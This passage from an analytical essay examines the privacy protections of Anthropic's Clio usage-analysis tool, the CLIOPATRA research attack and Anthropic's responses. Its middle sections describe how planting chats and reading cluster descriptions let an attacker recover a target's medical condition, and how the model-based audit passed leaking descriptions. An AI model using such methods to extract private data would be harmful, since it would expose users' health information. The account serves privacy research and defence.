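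Anthropic explains some of this on a public help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* As of November 2025, the page was accurate but easy to misread. Its assurance that employees have no access to raw conversations applies to research and aggregate product analysis. Only the last paragraph mentions "a different version of Clio" for safety work, whose results a few staff can link to accounts. The page doesn't mention that this version lacks the size thresholds and the audit. Someone who read only the list of protections would reasonably but wrongly think they applied to every run.

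### How well do the layers work?

Tamkin and colleagues tested the research version by having a model rate text for privacy on a five-point scale:

| Score | Who the text could identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An individual or a very small group | A résumé with personal details |
| 2 | A specific organisation or community | A jingle for a named start-up |
| 3 | A few thousand people | An invitation to visit Springfield, Ohio |
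| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of extra context | Recipes for regulars at a beachside café |
| 5 | Nobody | A question about lists and sets in Python |

Scores of 1 and 2 counted as private. About 10% of raw conversations fell into that range, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. Almost all the descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

The paper's text gives the size of this test as 5,000 conversations, but its table of runs lists 25,000 for the privacy benchmark. The difference matters because the main result is about clusters, which are far fewer. At 100 conversations per cluster, the figure the paper uses in its cost estimate, the test would have covered either 50 clusters or 250. Finding no leaks is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6% for 50 clusters, or about 1% for 250. A large run produces thousands of clusters,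 so even a 1% rate would mean dozens of leaks.

The result also depends on the model that did the rating. It correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test descriptions as private or non-private, which means it made about 25 errors. If every error was a missed leak, it missed about 4% of the 630 private examples. Tamkin and colleagues made those examples by adding fictional details, such as names and addresses, to harmless descriptions. Such leaks are probably easier to detect than a combination of facts that each look ordinary. Because Clio uses the same kind of model for its final audit, a leak that the model can't detect could pass the audit and also go uncounted in the test.

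None of this measures privacy in safety runs, where authorised staff can open the conversation itself.

### Why is there no formal guarantee?

Some systems for publishing data guarantee differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what the system publishes. In its basic form, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any given output by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so someone who sees the output can learn little about whether a particular record was in the data.

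Systems usually achieve this by adding random noise, which works well for numbers. A company can publish a count of 412 instead of 409 with little harm to the statistics, but there is no equally simple way to add noise to a sentence. Tamkin and colleagues offered no such guarantee, explaining that it is hard to apply to rich written descriptions. They also ruled out k-anonymity, which requires each record to look the same as at least k − 1 others. Clio's minimum cluster size resembles that rule, but the description of a cluster of 50 people can still include a detail about one of them.

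Clio's developers relied on several imperfect layers of privacy protection and tested the result. This is reasonable if the layers fail independently, but the developers acknowledged that failures might be correlated.

### An attack from outside

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a paper accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, showed that an attacker could make the layers fail together. The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. Their hypothetical attacker wants to find out which disease a particular person discussed with a chatbot.

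The attacker starts out knowing the person's age, gender and at least one symptom, as well as a list of 47 possible diseases, the models Clio uses and its minimum cluster size. The attacker can also read the cluster descriptions and plant chats in the traffic Clio analyses. For ethical reasons, Annamalai and colleagues used 100 synthetic medical chats as targets and mixed them with real chats from WildChat.

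In their headline result, the attacker recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases with nearly 100% precision, meaning that almost every answer was correct. That figure comes from a copy of Clio running on Qwen models, which are made by the Chinese company Alibaba. With Claude models, the attack worked much less often. The table counts only cases in which the attacker was confident enough to answer:

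| Models in the copy of Clio | Symptoms known | Chats in the run | Targets with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1 | 1,000 | 65% |
| Claude | 1 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Claude | 5 | 1,000 | 26% |
| Claude | 5 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Claude | 5 | 100,000 | 2% |

Every answer in the Claude rows was correct. When the attacker also guessed in the uncertain cases, the success rate for Claude with one known symptom rose to 34%. A separate version of the attack, in which a language model read the cluster descriptions, succeeded 39% of the time. Guessing without Clio's output succeeded 22% of the time.

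The 65% figure therefore overstates the danger to Claude users, especially since Anthropic's recent runs have covered about 250,000 conversations each. But 2% isn't zero, and Annamalai and colleagues argue that a privacy system has to protect everyone in the data, including people with unusual conversations. Even the largest run revealed the disease with certainty for two of their 100 targets.

Their result for the final audit is more worrying. They ran the audit separately on 163 cluster descriptions that had leaked a disease, and it flagged none of them. More than half received the top score of 5, partly because the auditing model rated age, gender and symptoms as too general to identify anyone. That is fair for a reader who knows nothing about the person, but the attacker already knows who the person is and needs only the disease. Clio's scale measures whether a description identifies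 someone, so it can miss a description that reveals something new about someone the reader has already identified.

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked Urania, a similar system with differential privacy. With Claude models and ε = 25, only 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. The formal guarantee at that setting offers almost no protection, since e^25 is about 72 billion. The benefit therefore came from the noise, which sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description. Urania's results are also less useful, in part because they cover fewer topics.

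### Anthropic's response and its own audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publication. By their account, the company replied promptly, questioned how feasible the attack was, and acknowledged the overall risk. It was exploring better filtering of sensitive details and tighter limits on access to Clio. The researchers doubt these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee.

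In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of its pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR. Anthropic staff had reviewed every cluster description before sharing it with the researchers. The company then released the aggregate data to the public, which made possible leaks a more pressing concern.

Anthropic had also commissioned an audit from a privacy lab at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify people from the clusters that Anthropic planned to publish. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation, but it plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially in future studies.

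The audit is useful evidence about the privacy risk from someone who only reads the published data. It didn't test the attack in *CLIOPATRA*, because the auditors worked from finished clusters and couldn't plant conversations beforehand. Anthropic considered planted conversations separately and judged them impractical. It publishes the sampling window only after a study, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in the random sample, form a cluster and pass human review.

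Annamalai and colleagues replied that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details in advance. This is a gap in Anthropic's analysis, which mainly considered a malicious researcher who tries to design a harmful study, not one who also plants chats. Annamalai and colleagues added that Clio's privacy then depends on how hard it is to insert many conversations, potentially millions, and that Anthropic itself has reported abuse on that scale.

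Random sampling still protects people, however many chats an attacker plants. If Anthropic sampled 250,000 conversations from a hypothetical total of ten million, the target's conversation would have a 2.5% chance of being included. Even at the 2% success rate from the run of 100,000 chats, the attack would expose a given target about once in 2,000 attempts. An attacker who targeted thousands of people might expose a few, but Annamalai and colleagues haven't tested an attack on many people at once.

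All of this concerns descriptions that outsiders can read. Anthropic doesn't publish the results of safety runs, so this attacker couldn't see them. Those runs mainly expose users' information to Anthropic's own authorised staff, and the August threat model explicitly excludes the company's internal use of the tool.

### Is the intrusion justified?

Tamkin and colleagues describe several ethical risks. One is that Anthropic might punish innocent users who end up in a suspicious cluster, which is why people investigate before the company acts. Clio could also harm groups, because aggregate data can reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any member. Their finding that Japanese and Chinese conversations discuss elder care more often is harmless, but a similar finding about drug use might not be.

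The Clio paper also warns that someone could misuse such a tool in ways that threaten privacy or civil liberties. The method that groups accounts by their interest in search keywords could also group them by their interest in strikes or protests, and the analyst would only have to change the question. The paper lists several safeguards, including strict access controls, limits on the data Clio collects and how long Anthropic keeps it, and the absence of any analysis by geography. The last safeguard has weakened since 2024. Anthropic's analysis before the 2026 midterms covered only US conversations, so the company can now at least select conversations by country.

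Government access is harder to deal with. It came up in the consultation with civil society experts that McCain led, and the paper calls it an important consideration but describes no specific remedy. Access controls restrict employees, but a court can order a company to hand over its data. A safety run also creates a new list of accounts, grouped by what their owners discussed, that a government could request. Deleting results quickly would probably help more than limiting which employees can see them.

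The last risk is that users may find the system invasive and lose trust in it. Tamkin and colleagues responded by publishing how Clio works and sharing some of what it finds. They argue that the underlying techniques were already widely available, so the question is whether using them on these conversations is justified. They believe the privacy protections and the benefit to society justify it. That argument is stronger for research runs, which have all the protections, than for safety runs.

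The best argument for safety runs is that the alternative also intrudes on users. Without Clio, Anthropic would still run classifiers on conversations, and its staff would still read some of the flagged ones. If Clio helps the company correct false positives, reviewers should have fewer innocent conversations to read. Suppose they read 1,000 flagged conversations and 400 are harmless (invented numbers). Halving the false positives would mean they read 200 fewer harmless conversations. When a résumé is flagged by mistake, a stranger can see someone's name, address and work history.

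This argument is sound, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large the benefit is. Clio also leads staff to conversations that no classifier had flagged, and the company hasn't published figures showing whether staff now read more or fewer private conversations.

### Leaving the data with the customer

In 2026 the same conflict arose for Anthropic's business customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* stated that from 9 June the company would keep prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days for safety purposes, even for organisations with zero-retention agreements. Consumer plans were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations for those purposes.

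Anthropic kept requests because it can't detect coordinated misuse if it discards each one after checking it. Many customers accepted this reason but still couldn't use the models, particularly in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, offered a compromise in which customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. The systems send any alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* had previewed a similar approach in August 2026.

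Anthropic's system entered public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system's alerts contain no prompts or answers, and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the provider runs the safeguards itself.

This removes the exposure to Anthropic's staff that comes with a Clio safety run, but it gives up some enforcement power. A bank has good reason to investigate stolen credentials or an AI agent that has broken into its database, but an organisation that was itself misusing Claude would have little reason to act on the alert. Clio exposed the keyword network by comparing unrelated accounts, and neither Anthropic's announcement nor Pogorelec describes comparing one customer's traffic with another's.

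The option is also available only to organisations. Someone on a Free or Pro plan can't move their conversations into storage they control, and Anthropic can include those conversations in a safety run.
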